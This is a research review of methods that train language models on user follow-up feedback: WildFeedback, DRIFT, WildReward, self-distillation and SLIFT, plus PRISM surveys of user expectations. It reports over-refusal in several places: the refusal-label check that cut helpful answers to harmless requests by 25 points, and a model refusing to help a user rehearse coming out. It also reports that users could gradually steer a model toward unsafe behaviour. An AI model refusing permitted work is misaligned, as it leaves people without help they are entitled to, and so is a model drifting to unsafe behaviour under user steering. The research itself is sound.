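### Asking a stronger model for the better answer

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model for the rewriting. It started with 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4o checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about missing detail. It classified 27,711 messages as showing dissatisfaction and 8,186 as showing satisfaction. Its agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which the method mostly depends on.

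GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted, for instance "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer using that summary as an instruction. Another instruction required the answer to be safe, because some users want things the assistant should not provide. This gave 20,281 pairs, each with the new answer as the preferred one and the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one.

In a second version of the dataset, the small model being trained writes both answers, one with the summary and one without. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o's preferred answers matched the user's wishes better than the rejected ones over 70% of the time, but the small models' preferred answers did so only about half the time. The team therefore removed the small models' pairs in which the preferred answer was no better than the rejected one. They kept all of GPT-4o's pairs,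 including those with the same problem.

The most distinctive part of WildFeedback is its check, in which Shi and colleagues gave the LLM judge a checklist of what the user had asked for. Without the checklist, GPT-4o often preferred a plain answer to one tailored to the user's wishes. This bias matters for every study here that uses an LLM judge. With the checklist, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4o inferred the checklist from what the user wrote, so any misreading affects both the training data and the test.

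WildFeedback is meant for pooled training. Shi and colleagues wanted to learn the preferences most users share, so they built the test set by sorting requests and preferences into 70 clusters and taking the ten most typical cases from each. Removing duplicates and nonsense left 540 cases. The test users do not appear in the training data. But users who want something unusual are unlikely to appear in the test, so the test can't measure whether training made the assistant worse for them.

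For comparison, the team trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of prompts, with GPT-4o choosing the better of two answers and no user involved. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 when GPT-4o supplied the answers:

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
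| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback as consistently better, but Qwen 2 was an exception, and the differences for the other two models were about two points. Most of the improvement could be achieved without any users. WildFeedback's advantage was clearer on the test built from users' complaints, where the LLaMA 3 model trained on it beat the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. With the checklist, its wins rose to 50.8%.

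### Keeping the complaint and renewing the better answer

Depending on a stronger model is expensive, and developers who already have the strongest model can't do it. In DRIFT, Wang and colleagues instead use the model being trained. They take the WildFeedback conversations that GPT-4 had labelled as dissatisfied and use the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one. The current model reads the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new answer, which becomes the preferred one. After one pass of DPO, the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round, while the rejected answers stay the same.

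Before the first round, the model is trained on 491 conversations in which the user complained about an answer and was then satisfied by the revised one. These provide the only answer pairs for which the user supplied both labels.

The reason for keeping old complaints is that models trained only on their own answers can run out of things to learn. Each DPO update pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. If the model writes both, they become more alike as it improves, and the two pushes start to cancel. Wang and colleagues put a lower limit on the average size of the update:

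average update ≥ β × τ × q × Δ

q is the share of pairs in which the model still gives the wrong order a probability of at least τ, and Δ is the average difference between the two pushes in those pairs. The limit is useful only if both stay above zero, as Wang and colleagues assume. This is plausible for Δ when the bad answer is fixed, since the model moves away from it. But q should shrink as the model learns to tell good answers from bad ones, so the result doesn't guarantee that training will stay useful indefinitely. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score on WildBench, a set of hard requests from real WildChat users, peaked at 52.5 in the fourth of five rounds and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

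Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with SPIN, a method that treats the answers users liked as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. After two rounds of SPIN, the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. This is probably because the liked answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and were poor targets for a newer model that could already do better.

DRIFT's own results depend a good deal on the measure. These are the scores after two rounds on the full set of complaints:

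| Model and stage | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| After the warm start | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| After DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| After the warm start | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| After DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

Nearly all of the gain on WildBench came from the DRIFT rounds, but most of the gain on AlpacaEval with the length correction came from the 491 warm-start pairs, and the larger model's score fell afterwards. Much of DRIFT's gain in raw win rate therefore probably came from longer answers.

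It is also unclear how much the complaints matter. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure with rejected answers from UltraFeedback, which nobody had complained about. On WildBench, the larger model scored 59.3, slightly higher than with real complaints, and the smaller one scored 50.3, slightly lower. When the model wrote its preferred answers without access to the complaint, the results were only a little worse. DRIFT may work mainly because it contrasts a newer model's answers with an older model's weaker ones.

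### Scoring answers by how users received them

Reward models are usually trained on two answers to the same prompt, but conversation logs normally contain only one. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead train a reward model to predict how a user would receive a single answer. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort follow-up messages from WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. The example replies below are invented.

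| Level | Possible reply to the packing list | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "You put ski gloves in, it's July" | 2 |
| Neutral | "What's the tram fare?" | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Nice, could you do one for Porto too?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thanks" | 4 |

In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. To find more positive cases, Peng and colleagues relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message within two turns of it that had positive feedback. This added 12,310 examples. They based the method on a check of 20 cases, in which the relabelling was right 90% of the time. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

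Some of these labels don't reflect the user's opinion. When a message is unclear, the instructions allow the labelling model to assign a high or low level based on its own judgement of the answer's quality. Peng and colleagues don't say how often this happened. In those cases, the reward model learned gpt-oss-120b's preferences from labels treated as user feedback.

The reward model learns three yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score adds up the probabilities:

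R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 2.2. These scores should be comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, which only have meaning relative to another answer to the same prompt. A developer could therefore use one threshold to flag bad answers in any conversation.

Some of the complaints in a log are about refusals that were right. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for cases in which a user complained after the assistant had properly declined a harmful request, and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. The effect on their model with 4 billion parameters was surprisingly large:

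| Test | Without the refusal check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The check improved results on harmful requests, which Peng and colleagues emphasise, but it also lowered the score on harmless ones by 25 points. An assistant trained with this reward model could start refusing requests it should help with. Because so few labels can change both results this much, a developer would need to test the reward model on both kinds of request before using it.

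The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results on general benchmarks. It was the best of the ten models tested at choosing correct answers over more attractively presented wrong ones (69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model). On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0%, while several conventional models scored over 93%. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO, choosing the best and worst of eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. When they generated the answers once in advance, the average reached only 58.6.

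The packing list's score depends on how gpt-oss-120b labels "shorter, and I'm travelling with a baby". It might label the message a correction, which would give the forty-item list a 2. But the user had not asked for a short list or mentioned a baby, so the list contained no error, and the message might instead be labelled neutral and excluded. A 2 would apply to the whole list, and one case isn't enough to determine whether the length, the six headings or the missing nappies caused the complaint. From thousands of similar cases, the reward model could learn that long packing lists tend to annoy people, but not that this user wants short ones, because its input includes nothing about the user beyond the current conversation.

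Peng and colleagues were not trying to learn individual preferences, so when they built a test set of 948 answers from the log, they checked the complaints by hand and discarded as noise any that reflected personal taste. A complaint such as "Shorter" could easily have been discarded. Complaints about personal taste are some of the most useful messages in the log for a developer who wants adjustable behaviour.

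### Comparing the model's predictions with and without the reply

The methods described so far turn a user's reply into a label, a summary or a new answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip this step. A capable model can usually correct its answer after the user complains, so they train it to respond from the start as it would if it had already seen the complaint. They call this self-distillation because the same model serves as teacher and student.

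The model first processes the conversation x and the answer y as usual, recording the probability it assigned to each token (a word or word fragment). It then processes the same answer again, this time with the user's next message o in the prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer. Each token gets a score:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

If the reply makes token yᵢ less likely, the score is negative and training lowers the token's probability in the ordinary prompt, without the reply; if the reply makes the token more likely, training raises that probability. A reply unrelated to the answer should leave the probabilities nearly unchanged, so the model learns almost nothing from it. In examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores after a request to make an email more formal, while all the scores were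 close to zero after an unrelated arithmetic question.

Suppose the model has written the fifteenth item on the packing list and gives a probability of 0.9 to starting another item and 0.1 to stopping. With "shorter" in the prompt, these become 0.3 and 0.7. The original list continued, so the token that started the sixteenth item gets a score of log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. Training on this score makes the model less likely to continue, and therefore more likely to stop, without anyone having to write a fifteen-item list.

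This formula also treats a new fact, such as the news about the baby, like a correction. If the original list included a surfboard, that news might lower the surfboard's probability from 0.05 to 0.01, for a score of −1.6. Training would then make surfboards less likely for everyone who asks what to pack for Lisbon. The method filters out replies that are irrelevant to the answer, but a new fact about the same task is relevant, so it stays in. Across a large log, facts about individual travellers may partly cancel out, while complaints about length would add up if most of those users want the same change.

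Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that self-distillation serves the user's interests. It assumes that a user chooses each reply with a probability that rises with its value to them, r(x,y,o), and that the model updates on the reply like a perfect Bayesian reasoner. The score for a whole answer, averaged over possible replies, is then r(x,y) − log Z(x,y), where r(x,y) is the answer's average value to the user and Z(x,y) is the term that makes the reply probabilities add up to 1. They call these assumptions idealised, but a further problem is that Z also depends on the answer. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user replies, r and log Z rise equally and the score doesn't change. So even if the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't show that better answers get higher scores, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

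For the main experiment, the team trained on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which yielded some 50,000 replies. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding requests. When the team used random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but dropped slightly on the hard requests. The method can therefore still help with unfiltered conversations, but it works better with conversations already selected for user feedback.

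For comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on the answers in the same conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. As with SPIN, the answers in an old log were bad examples for a newer model, even though users' reactions to them were still useful.

Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person. In these experiments, a separate language model simulated a user with fixed preferences, such as for concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. Another model learned three compatible preferences in sequence over 1,500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones.

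These simulated users commented on style after every answer and never changed the subject, whereas most real follow-ups contain no clear feedback. The model that played the user also judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn quickly from consistent feedback, but not that real users provide it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that fast adaptation is also a risk, because a user could gradually steer the model towards unsafe behaviour and the formula does not distinguish this from ordinary feedback.

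### What each method needs and discards

| Method | What it needs besides the log | Where the better answer comes from | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | Several conversations per user, a reward model for filtering | The model's own revision | Light users, requests without feedback |
| RLHI, user-based rewards | Several conversations per user, a reward model | The best of 64 attempts | Reactions to particular answers, unless the summary includes them |
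| WildFeedback | A stronger model | The stronger model | Unusual preferences, in the test set |
| DRIFT | Labels for complaints, a few revisions that satisfied users | The current model | Most praise |
| WildReward | A labelling model | Not needed | Neutral messages, the wording of a complaint |
| Self-distillation | A model good enough to use feedback | Not needed | Answers without a reply |

Not all of the methods in the table would let a developer offer settings for individual users. Only RLHI uses a person's history from real logs. Self-distillation could give each user a separately adapted model, but the developer would have to store and check a different set of changes for every user. A persona summary, by contrast, is a few lines of text that the user could read and correct. As tested, the other three methods can change only the default behaviour.

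DRIFT used labels that GPT-4 had produced, although it doesn't need a stronger model to write answers. Self-distillation needs no labels, but its best results came from conversations that GPT-4o had selected. Only its run on random WildChat conversations relied only on the conversation log, and Qwen3-8B gained less from that run than from the selected conversations.

The published scores don't show which method is best. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B has a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 20.9% in Jin and colleagues' paper and 33.1% in Peng and colleagues' paper, which used a different judge. That gap is larger than most of the improvements reported here. These teams also trained only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model may have less to learn from complaints about ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

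None of the methods learns anything from the fifteen-item list that the Lisbon user received last, because the user left without replying.

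## Whether follow-up feedback adds usable information

When a model improves after training on conversation logs, the users' feedback may account for little of the gain. If a stronger model wrote the improved answers used for training, the gain may come from imitating that model. Training on real requests may also help regardless of what the users said next. To isolate the effect of the feedback, researchers have to generate the improved answers twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Jin and colleagues made that comparison with one small model, and most of the gain appeared without the complaint. Liu and colleagues made it with a stronger model writing the answers, and their mixed results led to a dispute over whether the problem lay in the feedback or the evaluation.

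### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat whose answers had drawn a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request twice, once given only the request and once also given the original answer and the complaint. For comparison, they had it write new answers to randomly chosen requests.

The team then used SFT to train two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder. These are the scores with WildChat data, averaged over five training runs:

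| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| Criticised requests, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Criticised requests, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

The last two rows differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint. Showing it the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered both on WildBench, where Mistral lost about 20 points. With LMSYS data, Vicuna gained slightly on MT-Bench, Mistral stayed level, and both again fell on WildBench. The largest improvement, Mistral's 75-point gain on WildBench, came from fresh answers to random requests, without any feedback. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would attribute to user feedback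 a gain that came from GPT-4o-mini.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench and MT-Bench reward different things. WildBench questions average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and usually state what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

The training data offer two further explanations. GPT-4o-mini also chose which messages counted as complaints. In the test that separated praise, complaints and everything else, only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints actually were. If the training set was similar, many answers were rewritten to suit a message that wasn't about them, such as a new request.

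Even a genuine complaint can produce a bad training example, because the team paired each rewritten answer with the user's earlier request. The answer may then include details that request never mentioned, such as nappies on a packing list for someone who hadn't mentioned a baby. A check with a reward model is consistent with this explanation. Given only the original WildChat request, the model scored the answer that used the complaint above the fresh one in 9% of cases. When it was given the complaint too, the figure rose to 44%. The rewritten answers responded to the complaint, but much of what they added didn't fit the original request.

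### Planting errors to test the feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose 2024 method of learning from feedback Liu and colleagues had criticised, replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They argue that feedback helps a great deal and that LLM judges miss the improvement.

The researchers planted errors in answers so that they would know for certain what was wrong. They started with o3, an OpenAI model, and its answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts might lose its condition and delete every account. Human annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and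 agreed that 92% were wrong.

For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short user complaint explaining how to fix it. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

The team repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of real feedback from open datasets of English conversations, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each revision had addressed the user's complaint.

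| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

In the paper's own tables, Qwen3-8B's rate on planted errors rises from 49.2% to 80.8%, still a gain of over 30 points. A large gain is unsurprising because the complaint was always right and told the model exactly what to change. Real users are often vaguer, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried weaker complaints on a smaller sample. Simply saying that the answer was wrong raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, and pointing to the problem without solving it raised it to about 66%. Roughly a third of the full benefit therefore came from being told there was an error.

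### Why the judge prefers the other answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the revision Gemini 3 Flash made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one it made with feedback in 32.5%. The result for Qwen3-8B was similar. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their reward model.

Sometimes both revisions had fixed the problem, and the one made without feedback may have been better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where just the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A good judge should nearly always choose the corrected answer. On real conversations, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. On planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.8%, respectively.

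The judge's preference for revisions made without feedback seems to be partly due to polish. When a model classified the changes, revisions made with feedback contained more substantive corrections, while those made without it contained more changes to tone, length and formatting. The team also tried revising an answer first without feedback and then with it, hoping to get both kinds of improvement. The judge still preferred answers revised twice without feedback, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

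Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose a second reason, that a model has trouble judging corrections it couldn't make itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where Gemini could have fixed the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where Gemini had needed feedback. The researchers speculate that feedback contains information missing from the model's weights, in which case self-training could not replace it.

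However, the title's claim that language models can't detect this information is too strong. When the judge compared the original o3 answer with the faulty version, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. Even if every miss fell among the 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback, the judge would still have recognised more than three-quarters of those errors. It can usually detect an error when nothing else differs, but when two rewritten answers differ in many ways, it often overlooks the error or gives it too little weight. The problem may also depend on the model. In a small trial with GPT-OSS-20B as the reviser, the judge chose the corrected answer 95.2% of the time.

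For a developer, the remedy is to tell the judge what to check, as Shi and colleagues did with their checklist.

### How much of the dispute the reply settles

The results on planted errors are fairly solid, because human annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well on whether a revision had fixed the error (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). On real conversations, agreement was not far above chance, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples.

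Random mistakes in that measure would tend to hide a difference between the two kinds of revision, but the mistakes may instead favour the revision written with feedback. The evaluator and the model that writes that revision both see the complaint, so an answer that visibly responds to it could pass even if the answer is poor. The weak measure also affects the finding about the judge, because it determined which real cases the revision with feedback should have won. Some of the judge's apparent errors on those cases may have been correct choices, so the 54.6% on planted errors is better evidence of bias than the more striking 34% on real conversations.

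A revision can also address a complaint without being a better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call their measure an approximation on real conversations, because a user can be wrong or too vague for anyone to tell what would correct the answer. They didn't have people choose between the two revisions, because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and specialised for annotators to compare reliably. It is therefore unknown which revisions the users would have preferred.

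The reply also doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Judge bias could explain some of the reward model's preference for fresh answers, but a much weaker preference remained when the reward model was also given the complaint. In the training experiment, a general bias against feedback should have lowered scores on both benchmarks, but MT-Bench scores rose. The bias might be stronger for WildBench's long answers, but nobody has tested that. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they didn't train any models. Training changes how the model answers everyone, while a revision only has to work for one conversation.

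### Problems that users can't see

Feedback can also fail because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small models that worked on tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one experiment, the model acted as a customer service agent, and the customer could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to update. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

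Politeness distorted the feedback even when users could see the result. In an online shopping task, some users who had given up thanked the model for trying, and an early version of the reaction reader classified this as approval. After the first night, three of the five models trained on its selections had almost stopped buying anything. Each of the three had learned from between one and three of these thank-yous.

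Kongsilp also compared models that judged their own attempts with and without the user's words. After 14 days, models with the user's words averaged 23 out of 100 and models without them averaged 27, a difference well within the variation between runs. Models that learned from the true outcome averaged 63. The models were very small and the users were scripted, so these results are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in real products. They do show that reading a reaction correctly is not enough if the user is mistaken about the result.

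### Separating corrections from preferences

Before testing real feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed anything that reflected one person's wishes. They asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. This kept feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, but excluded feedback about taste or personal circumstances, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan.

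The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone, and the gains on real conversations apply only to the feedback that passed this filter. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as incorrect, and did not know enough to judge the rest. The annotator could see the model's reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. Liu and colleagues did not filter feedback this way, so their models also learned individual users' wishes as defaults.

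Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested whether sorting follow-up feedback matters in training. Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into separate points. It classes a point as a correction if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and as an optional refinement if an answer could be valid without it. Corrections go into the model's default behaviour. Vague remarks, contradictions and new requests lead to no update. In 15,000 real follow-ups processed with Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the points were corrections, 42.9% were refinements and 37.7% were unusable.

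SLIFT trains the default by self-distillation, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but uses only the corrections. A second component looks at each request and draft answer and decides whether a refinement is needed. The model being trained does all the sorting, so no stronger model contributes. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 |
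| DPO on rewritten answers | 82.0 | 43.8 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| SLIFT, corrections only | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| SLIFT, corrections and refinements both in the default | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| SLIFT in full | 86.4 | 47.7 |

IFEval is especially useful here because a program checks whether the answer followed each instruction, so an LLM judge's bias toward polished answers can't affect the score. Training on unsorted feedback lowered the model's score, while training on the corrections alone raised it. Adding the refinements removed most of that improvement. With a second model, Ministral 3 14B, adding them made almost no difference, so they don't harm every model.

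The comparison has weaknesses. Sorting may not explain the entire gap between SLIFT and the run on whole messages, because only SLIFT penalised drift from the original model. Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains for Qwen3-8B with self-distillation on whole messages, using different conversations. Li and colleagues also didn't test SLIFT's second component without user feedback, and a second look might improve a draft even without feedback. Another language model agreed with about 84% of the sorting decisions on real feedback, but no people checked them.

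Li and colleagues found that 31% of usable feedback was suitable for the default, compared with 47.9% in the other study. The two teams used different conversations and rules, so neither figure is a general rate. But both suggest that more than half of usable feedback should not directly change how an assistant treats everyone.

In the packing-list example, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter would reject the user's whole reply. Its instructions give "Make it shorter" as an example of subjective feedback, and the baby is a personal circumstance. If the user had pointed out that the list recommended the wrong plug adapter for Portugal, the filter would accept the correction because the error affects everyone who asks.

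Rejecting "shorter" is sensible for a single message, but a filter that examines one message at a time can't detect that most people want a shorter list. A developer would have to keep the rejected requests and count how many different people make them. The same records could support personal settings if they showed who made each request. SLIFT's second component can't provide such settings, because its only inputs are the request and the draft, and its instructions forbid assuming a preference that those inputs don't show. Neither team tested whether the feedback it kept out of the default would have improved later answers for the people who gave it.

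## What people say they expect, and how far they differ

Instead of inferring people's wishes from follow-up feedback, several research teams have asked them directly what they want from an assistant.

### What 1,500 people wrote

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in November and December 2023. Each participant imagined instructing an AI language model and wrote two to five sentences on how it should always behave. They then rated on sliders how much they cared about qualities such as accuracy, safety and creativity.

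In the second stage, the team asked each participant to have six conversations with real models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the best-rated model continued the conversation. This produced 68,371 rated answers in 8,011 conversations. Each rating has an identifier for the person who gave it, so researchers can compare what someone asked for with what they liked. PRISM can't show much about how long people want answers to be, though, because the team told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words.

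The statements vary widely. One person wanted creativity only on request, and another wanted the model to be friendly and uplifting. In a separate box for other wishes, one participant asked for answers that reflect Western cultural norms, and another for sensitivity to indigenous views. Someone else wanted brief answers, with more detail only when the user asks, which would settle the case of the Lisbon packing list.

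The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and 48% lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. About 65% were white, 59% had a university degree and 7% were 65 or older. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. Kirk and colleagues matched the American and British samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, which makes those two samples more representative but gives the two countries even more weight in the whole. All the participants did paid online studies in English, and 84% had already used a language model.

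### The same words with different meanings

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 statements by the values they mention. One researcher labelled every statement, and a second independently labelled a tenth of them. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49), so the counts below are approximate. The counts show how many people mentioned each subject and what they thought of it.

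| Subject | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Protection from harm | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value near half, and people meant different things by it. Most simply asked for facts. Among those who said more, some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted expert sources, a smaller group wanted peer-reviewed or fact-checked claims, and others wanted the truth even when it is unpopular. An assistant could not satisfy all of these people with one answer to a question on which experts agree but a vocal minority doesn't.

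People disagreed about human-like behaviour. Some wanted an assistant that sounds like a person and offers emotional support, even if the sympathy is an illusion, while others found this creepy or feared it would replace human relationships. They also disagreed about guardrails. Some asked for protection, others complained of censorship, and several in between wanted warnings they could override.

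Many statements also contained conditions, such as that the assistant should never sound human unless the user asks. Such conditions distinguish a default from adjustable behaviour, which a preference pair cannot record. But Kirk and colleagues had invited participants to describe how the model should adapt, and offered "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example. Respondents often repeated that contrast, so people probably think in such terms less readily than the statements suggest.

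The table also shows only what people thought to mention within a few minutes, not how many would support each behaviour if asked. In that time, 12% asked for adaptation, and most of the others didn't mention it either way. People may leave out things they want because assistants already do them. The coding scheme ignored specific requests about style, including brevity, so it can't show how many people want shorter answers.

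Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go further and argue that current training fails to identify what people want, since well-funded models still make things up. That doesn't follow, because a developer may know that people want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

### Statements compared with choices

Participants used sliders to rate the importance of accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which each averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, where scores averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

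After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the same people's survey answers. They suggest that people may struggle to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may also have had six conversations in which it never came up, or found none of the models' responses safe. Only the first two explanations would make the survey answers a poor guide. Nearly everyone also rated accuracy highly, so those ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

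Ratings have a different weakness in that they can reward factual errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who sincerely want the truth, and say so in their written statements, can still train a model away from it through their ratings.

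What people say they expect also covers concerns that rarely arise in use, so a developer could read thousands of conversations about a task such as packing without finding them. PRISM participants wrote about privacy, propaganda, children and help for terrorists. One described a model that refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

### Trade-offs and wording

Many participants asked for both accuracy and warmth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to research in which training a model to be warmer made it less accurate. Nobody writing a PRISM statement had to say how much accuracy they would give up for a kinder tone, so a statement that asks for both doesn't help a developer who has to choose between them.

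The meaning of an answer can also depend on how the question is worded. The survey in *DeliberationBench* (2026) has separate items on whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible when users know they are talking to a machine, and whether they should be even when users don't know. A PRISM participant who wrote that the assistant should sound human might agree with both items or only the first. With an open question, the analyst has to guess which. Closed questions avoid this problem but may draw opinions from people who had never considered the matter.

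In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants. Of these, 92% still stood by their 2023 statements. They rated six ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that rely on what users explicitly say or rate averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, past chats or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants considered the use of their chat history helpful but felt it took away some of their control.

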